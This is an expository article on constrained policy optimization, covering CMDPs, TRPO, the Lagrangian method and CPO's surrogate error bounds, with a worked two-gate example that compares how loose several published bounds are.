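# Constrained policy optimization with trust-region surrogate bounds

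## Constrained decision problems and trust-region policy updates

Constrained policy optimization is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a machine-learning system improves its behaviour by trial and error. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to increase one quantity, reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit that the expected cost must not exceed. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced the field's best-known algorithm, which shares the field's name and is abbreviated CPO. It trains neural-network controllers in small steps and is designed to keep every intermediate controller close to or under the limit. CPO builds on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier method for problems without cost limits, and the two share most of their definitions and techniques.

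### Reward, cost and the limit

Suppose a robot arm assembles widgets on a factory floor where people also walk. At each time step, the arm is in a state $s$ (its joint angles and the positions of the parts and people), takes an action $a$ (a set of motor commands) and arrives in a new state $s'$. Its policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$. Each finished widget earns a reward of 1, and each time step the arm spends reaching over their walkway incurs a cost of 1.

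A Markov decision process (MDP) is the mathematical form of such a task without the cost. It consists of the states, the actions, a reward function $R$, a distribution of starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A cost function $C$ and a cost limit $d$ turn it into a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The return $J$ and the cost return $J_C$ of a policy are expected sums over a whole trajectory:

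$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ makes later events count for less. Achiam and colleagues set it to 0.995 in their experiments, so a step over the walkway 200 steps from now weighs about 0.37 as much as one now. An arm that never left the walkway would have a cost return of $1/(1-0.995)=200$, so a limit of $d=10$ lets the arm spend about 5 per cent of its discounted time over the walkway.

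A policy is feasible if $J_C(\pi)\le d$, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to explain the method. For a small problem with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. The arm has continuous joint angles and unknown transition probabilities, so the practical approach is to search over the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network policy.

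### Why a designer may prefer a limit to a penalty

Instead of limiting the cost, a designer can subtract a fixed multiple of it from the reward and run ordinary reinforcement learning, but a large enough reward can then outweigh the cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

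The right penalty coefficient is hard to guess in advance. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. With a coefficient of 1, the robot incurred massive costs. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided them but never learned to earn any reward. A coefficient that works for one robot also may not work for another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that the same value could produce drastically different behaviour in different simulated robots, often with severely sub-optimal results.

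Some of this trouble would remain even with perfect tuning. Suppose the arm has two ways of working, a slow one with return 1 and cost return 0, and a fast one with return 3 and cost return 2, and the cost limit is 1. The best feasible policy chooses between them with a fair coin toss at the start of each run, for a return of 2 and a cost return of 1. If a penalty coefficient $p$ replaces the limit, the slow way scores 1 and the fast way scores $3-2p$, so the arm should always work fast when $p<1$ and always slowly when $p>1$. At $p=1$ every mixture ties, including the infeasible ones, so no fixed penalty singles out the coin toss. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* shows more generally that constrained MDPs belong to a class of problems that a stationary reward function cannot express.

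Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, in which an agent learns by trial and error without unacceptable accidents. They argued in part that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost does not make the system meaningfully safer. The limit $d$ marks that point, whereas under a penalty the agent keeps giving up reward to reduce cost further.

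Ray and colleagues also addressed the fair objection that constraints may only move the specification problem into the cost function. Somebody still has to write that function, and if it leaves out a hazard, a robot arm can meet its cost limit and still hurt someone. They answered that people's judgements can supply cost functions as well as rewards, and that a cost for striking a human should transfer between jobs better than a reward for assembling one particular product. They offered the second point as a conjecture. It is plausible, but it doesn't help if the cost function is wrong from the start.

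### Advantages, visited states and distances between policies

Improving a policy requires some way to compare single actions. The value function gives the expected return from a given state onward,

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

and the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed at $a$. Their difference is the advantage:

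$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

The advantage of an action $a$ measures how much more return it brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If the arm can expect a return of 20 from its present position, and 21.5 if it first moves left, then moving left has an advantage of 1.5. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)=Q_C^\pi(s,a)-V_C^\pi(s)$ has the same definition with cost in place of reward, so a positive value means the action has a higher expected cost than the policy's average in that state.

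The state distribution records where a policy spends its time:

$$d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\big(p_0(s)+\gamma\,p_1(s)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s)+\cdots\big),$$

where $p_t(s)$ is the probability that the arm is in state $s$ at time step $t$ when it follows $\pi$. The result is a discounted frequency of visits to each state, scaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. (The superscript distinguishes it from the limit $d$; the clash of letters is standard in this literature.) A cost return is then the average cost under this distribution divided by $1-\gamma$, which is where the 5 per cent above came from.

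Two measures express how far a new policy $\pi'$ departs from the current one in a given state. Total variation is half the summed change in the action probabilities, or equivalently the total probability that moves from some actions to others:

$$D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)|.$$

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

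$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

Total variation and KL divergence are both zero when the two policies are identical. If the arm moves left or right with equal probability and an update raises the probability of moving left to 0.6, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence is about 0.020. KL divergence is not symmetric, but for a change this small, swapping the two policies changes the result only in the fourth decimal place.

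### What the current policy's data leave open

Before accepting an update, the designer would like to know the candidate's cost return. The available data come from the current policy, and an exact identity, which Achiam and colleagues take from earlier work by Kakade and Langford, makes the gap visible:

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

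The cost advantages inside the brackets are those of the current policy, so they can be estimated from its data. But the average is over $d^{\pi'}$, the distribution of states that the new policy would visit. If the arm never leans across the aisle under the current policy but would under the new one, the data contain no information about what happens there.

In principle, one can reweight the old trajectories, giving each a weight equal to the product, over all its steps, of the new action probability divided by the old. These products can quickly become very large. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 9,100, so a few trajectories dominate the estimate. Achiam and colleagues cite the difficulty of this kind of off-policy evaluation as their reason for using a different approach.

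That route is a surrogate, an estimate that uses the states the current policy visited and changes only the actions:

$$L_\pi(\pi')=J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Each sample now needs only the probability ratio for its own action, not a product of ratios over the trajectory. The cost surrogate has the same form, with $J_C$ and $A_C^\pi$. At the current policy, a surrogate matches the true return in value and gradient, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the return. Matching gradients do not determine how small the step must be. That requires bounds on the surrogate's error, which are the theoretical core of CPO.

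Step size also matters in practice because distance in parameters is a poor guide to change in behaviour. The plain policy-gradient method moves the network's parameters some distance along $g$, the gradient of the return with respect to those parameters. But the same distance can change behaviour by very different amounts. For example, if a controller draws a motor command from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting $\mu$ by 0.1 changes its behaviour by a KL divergence of $0.1^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This is 0.005 when $\sigma=1$ and a hundred times as much, 0.5, when $\sigma=0.1$.

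An oversized policy update also degrades the data needed to correct it. A bad update to an image classifier leaves its training images unchanged, but a robot arm collects its next batch of experience with the updated policy. If that policy makes the arm repeatedly hit its mechanical stops, the arm will rarely reach a state from which it could relearn an assembly task. Neural-network policies are prone to this kind of collapse.

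### Trust Region Policy Optimization

TRPO limits the change in behaviour directly. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, began with a guarantee of steady improvement for updates that pay a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty coefficient that the theory recommends would have made the steps very small, so they replaced the penalty with a hard limit. Each update from the current policy $\pi_k$ solves

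$$\max_\theta\; L_{\pi_k}(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_\theta)[s]\big]\le\delta.$$

The policies that satisfy the limit form the trust region, and $\delta$ is its radius. Schulman and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ throughout. In the left-or-right example this permits a move from 0.50 to about 0.57. CPO reverses the order of the two policies in the KL divergence, but the practical step is the same because both versions have the same second derivative at the current policy.

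The limit applies to the KL divergence averaged over visited states. The original theory instead limits the largest KL divergence in any state, which would mean one constraint per state. Schulman and colleagues could test that version only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly, and they concluded that the average has a similar effect. That may be good enough for reward, but the substitution deserves more suspicion when safety is at stake, because a policy can stay inside the trust region on average and still change a great deal in a state it seldom visits.

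Even the averaged problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so TRPO approximates. Write $x=\theta-\theta_k$ for the change in parameters. A straight line $g^Tx$ stands in for the gain in the surrogate, and the quadratic $\tfrac12x^THx$ stands in for the average KL divergence, where the Fisher matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of that divergence at the current policy. No linear term appears, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there. The best direction is then $H^{-1}g$, known as the natural gradient. To find the length, insert $x=\beta H^{-1}g$ into $\tfrac12x^THx=\delta$ and solve for $\beta$:

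$$x=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^TH^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g.$$

For the bell-curve controller with $\sigma$ held fixed, $H$ is $1/\sigma^2$ and the formula moves the mean by $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$, about 14 per cent of a standard deviation at $\delta=0.01$. The step is therefore shorter for a more precise controller, a correction that the plain gradient lacked.

Natural-gradient methods before TRPO usually used a step-size multiplier fixed by hand. TRPO recomputes the step length at every update so that the step reaches the edge of the trust region. Schulman and colleagues found that this difference mattered on harder tasks. In their simulated locomotion tests, averaged over five runs, TRPO solved all the problems, while the older method did well on the two easier ones but failed to produce hopping or walking gaits that moved forward.

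Computing $H^{-1}g$ is the most computationally demanding step. Schulman and colleagues' policy for a two-legged walker had 8,206 parameters, so its Fisher matrix had about 67 million entries, and this number grows with the square of the number of parameters. The conjugate gradient method avoids forming the matrix. It solves $Hx=g$ by successive corrections, each along a direction chosen so that it does not undo the earlier ones. It needs only the product of $H$ with a given vector, which software that differentiates neural networks can compute in about the time it takes to compute one gradient. In exact arithmetic, the method would need up to as many corrections as there are parameters. Schulman and colleagues stopped after 10 and saw no faster learning with more. They also estimated $H$ from a tenth of the data to save time, so the resulting direction is an approximate solution to a system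 that is itself approximate.

TRPO uses a backtracking line search to guard against errors in its linear and quadratic approximations. Starting from the full step, it computes the actual surrogate and average KL divergence on the sampled states, and shrinks the step by a constant factor until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within $\delta$. Schulman and colleagues report that without this search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance". The search cannot detect a misleading batch because it uses the same data that produced the step.

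The trust-region update does not account for cost. CPO keeps its surrogate objective, trust region, conjugate gradients and line search, and adds the cost surrogate as another constraint.

### The Lagrangian method

The usual alternative to CPO is the Lagrangian method, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the typical way to solve a CMDP. It replaces the constrained problem with $\max_\pi\min_{\nu\ge0}\,J(\pi)-\nu\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, where the multiplier $\nu$ acts as an adjustable penalty. Training alternates between improving the policy with $\nu$ fixed and updating $\nu$ by $\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\nu_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$, so $\nu$ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The method is simple and works with almost any training algorithm, including TRPO. However, $\nu$ adjusts late because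 it carries over from one update to the next and responds only to violations that have already happened. In the arm's two-speed example, $\nu$ would rise past 1 while the arm works fast, then fall once the arm has slowed down. The learning rate $\alpha$ governs these swings. Achiam and colleagues warn that too small a value never meaningfully enforces the limit, while too large a value overcorrects and makes the policy overly cautious. CPO instead computes its multiplier afresh at every update.

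### Safety during training

The comparison between the two methods depends on when the limit has to hold. If the arm trains entirely in a simulator and only the finished policy is used in the factory, violations during training harm nobody, and a method whose cost settles below $d$ at the end is good enough. CPO addresses the harder case of an arm that learns on the real factory floor, where violations during training can do harm and the expected cost should therefore stay within the limit at every update as well as at the end.

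Final results alone cannot show whether a method manages that, yet *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies report only the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of time steps. In their experiments the limit $d$ applies to the undiscounted cost of an episode, so if episodes last $T$ steps on average, a cost rate of at most $d/T$ means that the average cost per episode during training was within the limit. They concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

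All these quantities are averages, and the limit in a CMDP also applies to an average. With $d=10$, an arm that incurs no cost in 99 runs and a cost of 500 in the hundredth has an average cost of 5, so it counts as feasible.

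## How far return and cost can change between two policies

CPO's bounds start from the exact identity, given earlier, for the difference between two policies' cost returns. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for rewards, and the same proof works for costs. As a sum over time, it reads

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_C^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

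The proof uses a telescoping sum. At each step of a trajectory generated by $\pi'$, the quantity $C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma V_C^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_C^\pi(s_t)$ has average $A_C^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, the cost advantage, for a given state and action. In the sum of these quantities weighted by $\gamma^t$, every value except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves the discounted cost of the trajectory minus $V_C^\pi(s_0)$. These two terms average to $J_C(\pi')$ and $J_C(\pi)$, since both policies start from the same distribution of states.

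A course note, *Performance Difference Lemma*, reaches the same result by recursion. If the agent takes one action from $\pi'$ and then follows $\pi$, its expected cost changes by the cost advantage of that action. Repeating the argument at each later state replaces $\pi$ with $\pi'$ one step at a time.

### The part that nobody can sample

Grouping the terms by state instead of by time recovers the earlier form of the identity, which averages over $d^{\pi'}$. This distribution is the only missing part, because sampling from it requires running the new policy.

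If the new policy's average cost advantage is zero or negative in every state, its cost return cannot exceed the old policy's, whichever states it visits. Schulman and colleagues make the corresponding point for reward, but add that when advantages are estimated, the average advantage will typically have the wrong sign in some states. Whether the update helps then depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

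Kakade and Langford also used the identity to warn that data from the current policy can show almost no room for improvement even when a much better policy exists. A small update changes the return in proportion to an average over the states that the current policy visits, but the gap to the best policy is an average over the states that the best policy visits. The problem arises when these two sets of states barely overlap. Kakade and Langford proposed restarting the agent from a more evenly spread set of states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a factory floor. CPO uses only the states that the current policy reaches.

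### Using the old states instead

The cost surrogate, as before, uses $d^\pi$ instead:

$$L^C_\pi(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Write $\bar A_C(s)$ for the new policy's average cost advantage in state $s$, that is, $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]$. Subtracting the surrogate from the identity gives its exact error:

$$J_C(\pi')-L^C_\pi(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(d^{\pi'}(s)-d^\pi(s)\big)\,\bar A_C(s).$$

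Both factors in the sum are zero when $\pi'=\pi$, because the state distributions then coincide and a policy's own advantages average to zero in every state. If the action probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, each factor grows roughly in proportion to a small step, so their product grows roughly with the square of the step. The error and its gradient are therefore zero at the current policy, so the surrogate matches the true cost return in value and gradient there. The same argument applies to reward.

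### Two gates in a row

Suppose a robot cart faces two gates in a row. It passes each gate it reaches with probability $p$ and otherwise turns aside. Passing both gates incurs a cost of 100. Every path ends in an absorbing state, which the cart never leaves and where it incurs no cost. The cart incurs the cost of passing both gates one step after the start, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the cost return is $0.99\times100\times p^2=99p^2$. An update that raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the cost return from 0.99 to 3.96.

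The surrogate is computed from the cost advantages at each gate, starting with the second. The expected cost from the second gate under the current policy is 10, so going through has a cost advantage of 90 and turning aside has one of −10. Their average under the new policy is $0.2\times90-0.8\times10=10$. At the first gate, the expected discounted cost is 9.9 for going through and 0.99 on average under the current policy, so the cost advantages are 8.91 for going through and −0.99 for turning aside. Their average under the new policy is 0.99.

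| State | Current policy's share of discounted time | New policy's share | New policy's average cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gate | 0.01000 | 0.01000 | 0.99 |
| Second gate | 0.00099 | 0.00198 | 10 |
| Absorbing state | 0.98901 | 0.98802 | 0 |

With the current policy's shares, the surrogate is $0.99+100\times(0.01\times0.99+0.00099\times10)=2.97$. With the new policy's shares, the same sum gives the true value, 3.96. The cart reaches the second gate twice as often after the update, but the surrogate counts the change at each gate as if behaviour at the other gate had stayed the same.

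For any new probability $p'$, the surrogate is $99(2pp'-p^2)$. This is the tangent line to the true curve $99p'^2$ at the current policy, and the gap between the two is $99(p'-p)^2$.

If the cost limit is 3, this update satisfies the surrogate constraint, but the new policy exceeds the limit by 32 per cent. A larger batch of data would not prevent this, because the calculation already uses exact cost advantages and visit frequencies.

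The trust region does not stop the update either. The KL divergence is about 0.044 at each gate, but the cart spends only 1.1 per cent of its discounted time at the gates, so the average is about 0.0005. That is a twentieth of the radius of 0.01 used in the TRPO and CPO experiments. A limit of 0.01 on the largest KL divergence in any state would have prevented the update.

### An identity for any function of the state

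To control errors of this kind, Achiam and colleagues prove a bound, their Theorem 1, on the difference in return between any two policies. Their proof starts by noticing that the telescoping sum does not need the value function. For any function $f$ of the state, define

$$\Delta_f(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma f(s')-f(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the $f$ terms cancel as before, and only the one for the starting state remains:

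$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_0)\big]+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi,\,s'}\big[\Delta_f(s,a,s')\big].$$

The starting term is the same for every policy, so it drops out of the difference between two of them:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi',\,s'}[\Delta_f]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi,\,s'}[\Delta_f]\Big).$$

Choosing $f=V^\pi$ turns $\Delta_f$ into the advantage on average. The second expectation is then zero, and Kakade and Langford's identity comes back.

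Because $f$ can be any function, the theorem holds even for an inaccurate value function, but the choice of $f$ affects the estimate's accuracy. In the two-gate example, with cost in place of reward, the true increase is 2.97. Setting $f=0$ gives an estimate of only 0.99, because it leaves out the effect of the change at the first gate on later costs. Using the current policy's cost values gives 1.98, as the surrogate did, and using the new policy's cost values gives exactly 2.97. Achiam and colleagues show that using the new policy's values always removes the error, but this would require evaluating every candidate policy, which the surrogate is meant to avoid.

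### Separating the states from the advantages

The next step isolates the new state distribution. Let $\bar\Delta_f(s)$ be the average of $\Delta_f$ in state $s$ when the action comes from $\pi'$. The expectation under the new policy then splits into two sums:

$$\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,\bar\Delta_f(s)=\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\bar\Delta_f(s)+\sum_s\big(d^{\pi'}(s)-d^\pi(s)\big)\,\bar\Delta_f(s).$$

The sum over $d^\pi$ uses only states that the current policy $\pi$ visits. Its actions come from $\pi'$, but we can use actions sampled from $\pi$ instead if we weight each one by the ratio $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$. The remaining sum is the error.

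Hölder's inequality bounds the error by the total change in the state distribution times the largest value that $\bar\Delta_f$ takes in any state:

$$\Big|\sum_s\big(d^{\pi'}(s)-d^\pi(s)\big)\,\bar\Delta_f(s)\Big|\le\|d^{\pi'}-d^\pi\|_1\;\epsilon_f,\qquad \epsilon_f=\max_s|\bar\Delta_f(s)|.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values over all states. Hölder's inequality also allows other norms for the two factors, and Achiam and colleagues suggest that these might lead to new bounds.

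### How far the state distribution can shift

The error bound still contains $d^{\pi'}$. A lemma removes it by tracing the shift in visited states back to the change in action probabilities. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix that takes a distribution over states to the distribution one step later under $\pi$, and let $p_0$ be the starting distribution. The discounted state distribution satisfies

$$d^\pi=(1-\gamma)\,p_0+\gamma P_\pi d^\pi.$$

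Write the same equation for $\pi'$, subtract, and collect the terms in $d^{\pi'}-d^\pi$:

$$d^{\pi'}-d^\pi=\gamma\,(I-\gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}\,(P_{\pi'}-P_\pi)\,d^\pi.$$

Read from right to left, this formula starts with the states that the current policy visits, then gives the difference made by taking one step with the new policy instead. The inverse matrix equals $I+\gamma P_{\pi'}+\gamma^2P_{\pi'}^2+\cdots$, so multiplying by it adds up the discounted effects of that difference over all later steps under the new policy.

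Each factor has a simple limit. Moving probability from state to state with $P_{\pi'}$ cannot increase the sum of absolute differences, so the inverse enlarges it by at most $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=1/(1-\gamma)$. The one-step difference cannot exceed the change in action probabilities that causes it, which is twice the total variation in each state. Together these give

$$\sum_s\big|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^\pi(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s].$$

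The average on the right runs over the states of the current policy, so its data suffice to estimate it.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the possibility that one changed action affects every later state. Suppose the cart's first action sends it into one of two rooms, which it can never leave. If an update moves 0.1 of the probability from one room to the other, the two state distributions differ by $2\gamma\times0.1$ in total. The average total variation between the policies is $(1-\gamma)\times0.1$, because the cart spends only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its discounted time at the choice. The lemma then holds with equality, so no smaller constant would be correct for every problem.

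### The theorem and its two corollaries

Substituting the lemma into the Hölder step gives Theorem 1, which holds for any $f$ and any two policies:

$$\bigg|J(\pi')-J(\pi)-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi,\,s'}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}-1\Big)\Delta_f\Big]\bigg|\le\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_f}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts an average per step into a return, and the other comes from the lemma. The $-1$ beside the probability ratio subtracts the current policy's own expectation. Achiam and colleagues call the bounds tight in the sense that both sides are zero when the policies are identical, but the bounds can be far from the actual change when the policies differ.

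With $f=V^\pi$, the estimate inside the theorem becomes the surrogate. For return, the danger is that the new policy does worse than the surrogate predicts, so the useful corollary is a lower bound:

$$J(\pi')\ge L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big],\qquad \epsilon=\max_s\big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A^\pi(s,a)]\big|.$$

For cost, the danger lies in the other direction, so the corollary is an upper bound:

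$$J_C(\pi')\le L^C_\pi(\pi')+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big],\qquad \epsilon_C=\max_s|\bar A_C(s)|.$$

If the right-hand side is at most $d$, the new policy is feasible, so a designer could in principle certify it before running it. This is difficult in practice because $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states, including those the current policy has never reached. If the cart never reached the second gate under its current policy, the designer could not detect the high cost advantage there, however much data they collected from that policy.

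### From total variation to KL divergence

Trust-region methods limit KL divergence, so the corollaries need one more conversion. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$ for any two distributions. When the robot arm's probability of moving left rises from 0.5 to 0.6, Pinsker's limit is about 0.10, almost exactly the true total variation. Jensen's inequality then moves the average inside the square root. It applies because the square root is concave, so an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average:

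$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]}.$$

Both corollaries still hold when the right-hand side replaces the average total variation. The bounds are then in terms of the average KL divergence, which TRPO and CPO compute at each update. CPO's per-update guarantees follow from these bounds.

Jensen's inequality is nearly tight when the policy changes by a similar amount in every state, but very loose when a few rarely visited states account for all of the change, as in the two-gate example.

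### How loose the bound is at the gates

For the update from 0.1 to 0.2, the average total variation is 0.0011 and $\epsilon_C$ is 10. The upper bound on the new cost return is

$$2.97+\frac{2\times0.99\times10}{0.01^2}\times0.001099\approx221.$$

The true value is 3.96. Even a cart that always went through both gates would have a cost return of 99, so a bound of 221 rules nothing out.

The excess arises in three steps of the derivation. The surrogate's true error is 0.99. Hölder's inequality doubles this to 1.98 because it treats the absorbing state as if its average cost advantage were −10 instead of 0. The limit on the inverse matrix then multiplies the allowance by 100, to 198. This factor allows for a cart that stays in the wrong place permanently, but this cart reaches the absorbing state one step later under either policy. The last step counts changes in action probabilities instead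 of changes in the next state. At the second gate, both actions lead to the absorbing state, so the change in action probabilities there does not affect the next state, but it still raises the allowance to 218.

The KL version is much worse. Pinsker's inequality raises the allowance from 218 to 324, and Jensen's inequality raises it to about 3,090.

The total-variation allowance stays about 220 times the true error even for smaller steps, because both shrink with the square of the step. With a limit of 3 on the cost return, the true constraint allows any $p'$ up to 0.174. The surrogate allows values up to 0.202, some of which exceed the limit, while the total-variation bound allows values only up to 0.109. A method that used this bound would be safe here, but one update would cover only about an eighth of the distance the limit allows.

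### What improved on the earlier bounds

Kakade and Langford had already bounded the error for one kind of update. Their new policy is a mixture that follows the current policy with probability $1-\alpha$ and a target policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The chance that the agent has not yet taken an action from the target policy by time $t$ is $(1-\alpha)^t$, and as long as it has not, its states have the same distribution as before. Only the remaining cases contribute to the error. In the notation used here, the resulting allowance is

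$$\frac{2\alpha^2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\alpha)\big)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the target policy's largest average advantage in any state. A neural-network update does not normally produce a mixture of this kind, so the result did not apply to the methods that practitioners wanted to use.

*Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) proposed choosing each new policy to maximize a lower bound on its improvement. The bound used the largest policy change in any state. Schulman and colleagues also used a maximum when they extended the guarantee to all stochastic policies. One of their two proofs runs the two policies together. If the total variation distance between them is at most $\alpha$ in every state, their actions can be drawn jointly so that they agree with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the trajectories stay identical until the first disagreement.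 Their bound allows for a surrogate error of $4\gamma\epsilon\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any single action.

The earlier bounds use the maximum divergence between the two policies over all states, so they provide no guarantee for TRPO's actual updates, which limit only the average divergence. Achiam and colleagues fixed this by proving a lemma that bounds the change in state distribution using the average divergence. Replacing the average with the maximum recovers the earlier results, up to constants that depend on the assumptions.

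Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, the journal successor to the 2013 paper, adopted the average and tightened the other factor. The changes in a state distribution add up to zero, so adding the same constant to the advantage in every state leaves the error unchanged. They could therefore replace the largest absolute average advantage with half its span, the difference between its highest and lowest values over all states. Their version also lets the states come from a third policy, which need not be either of the two under comparison. (Their printed form of Pinsker's inequality lacks a factor of 2. For the arm's change from 0.5 to 0.6, it would require 0.2 to be at most 0.1.)

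All five results apply to the two-gate update, a mixture in Kakade and Langford's sense. At each gate, the cart follows its old policy with probability 8/9 and goes straight through with probability 1/9.

| Bound | Measure of the policy change | Measure of the advantages | Allowance for an error of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | Mixing probability | Largest average in any state, target policy | 1,833 |
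| Pirotta and colleagues | Largest change in any state | Half the span of the averages | 9,900 |
| Schulman and colleagues | Largest total variation, squared | Largest for any single action | 35,640 |
| Achiam and colleagues | Average total variation | Largest average in any state, new policy | 218 |
| Metelli and colleagues | Average total variation | Half the span of the averages | 109 |

Averaging gives a much smaller allowance here because the policy changes only at the gates, where the cart spends little of its discounted time. It can also give a larger one. If the target policy never chose any of the current policy's actions in any state, then with the same mixing probability $\alpha=1/9$ and $\gamma=0.99$, Kakade and Langford's original allowance would be 12 times smaller than that of Achiam and colleagues, because it has the smaller factor $1/(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))$ where theirs has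 $1/(1-\gamma)$. This comparison does not matter for neural networks, because Kakade and Langford's bound does not cover their updates.

### Long horizons

None of these refinements removes the strong dependence on the discount factor. The coefficient $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ in Theorem 1 is 19,800 at $\gamma=0.99$, 79,600 at $\gamma=0.995$ (the value CPO's experiments used), and about 2 million at $\gamma=0.999$.

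Some limits apply to the average cost per step over an infinite horizon, without discounting. Agnihotri (2025) notes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that the discounted identity degenerates as $\gamma$ approaches 1. His bound for average rewards and costs depends on how quickly the Markov chain induced by a policy mixes, meaning how quickly the agent's state stops depending on where it started. Mixing speed is a sensible quantity to use because the two-gate bound failed mainly by assuming that the cart would never recover from an early difference.

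For episodes of fixed length, the number of steps $T$ plays the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Recent research on training language models includes bounds of this type, with each answer treated as one episode. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the total variation between two policies' distributions over whole sequences is at most the sum of their expected total variations at individual steps. One of its bounds replaces each expectation with the maximum over states, as TRPO's theory did.

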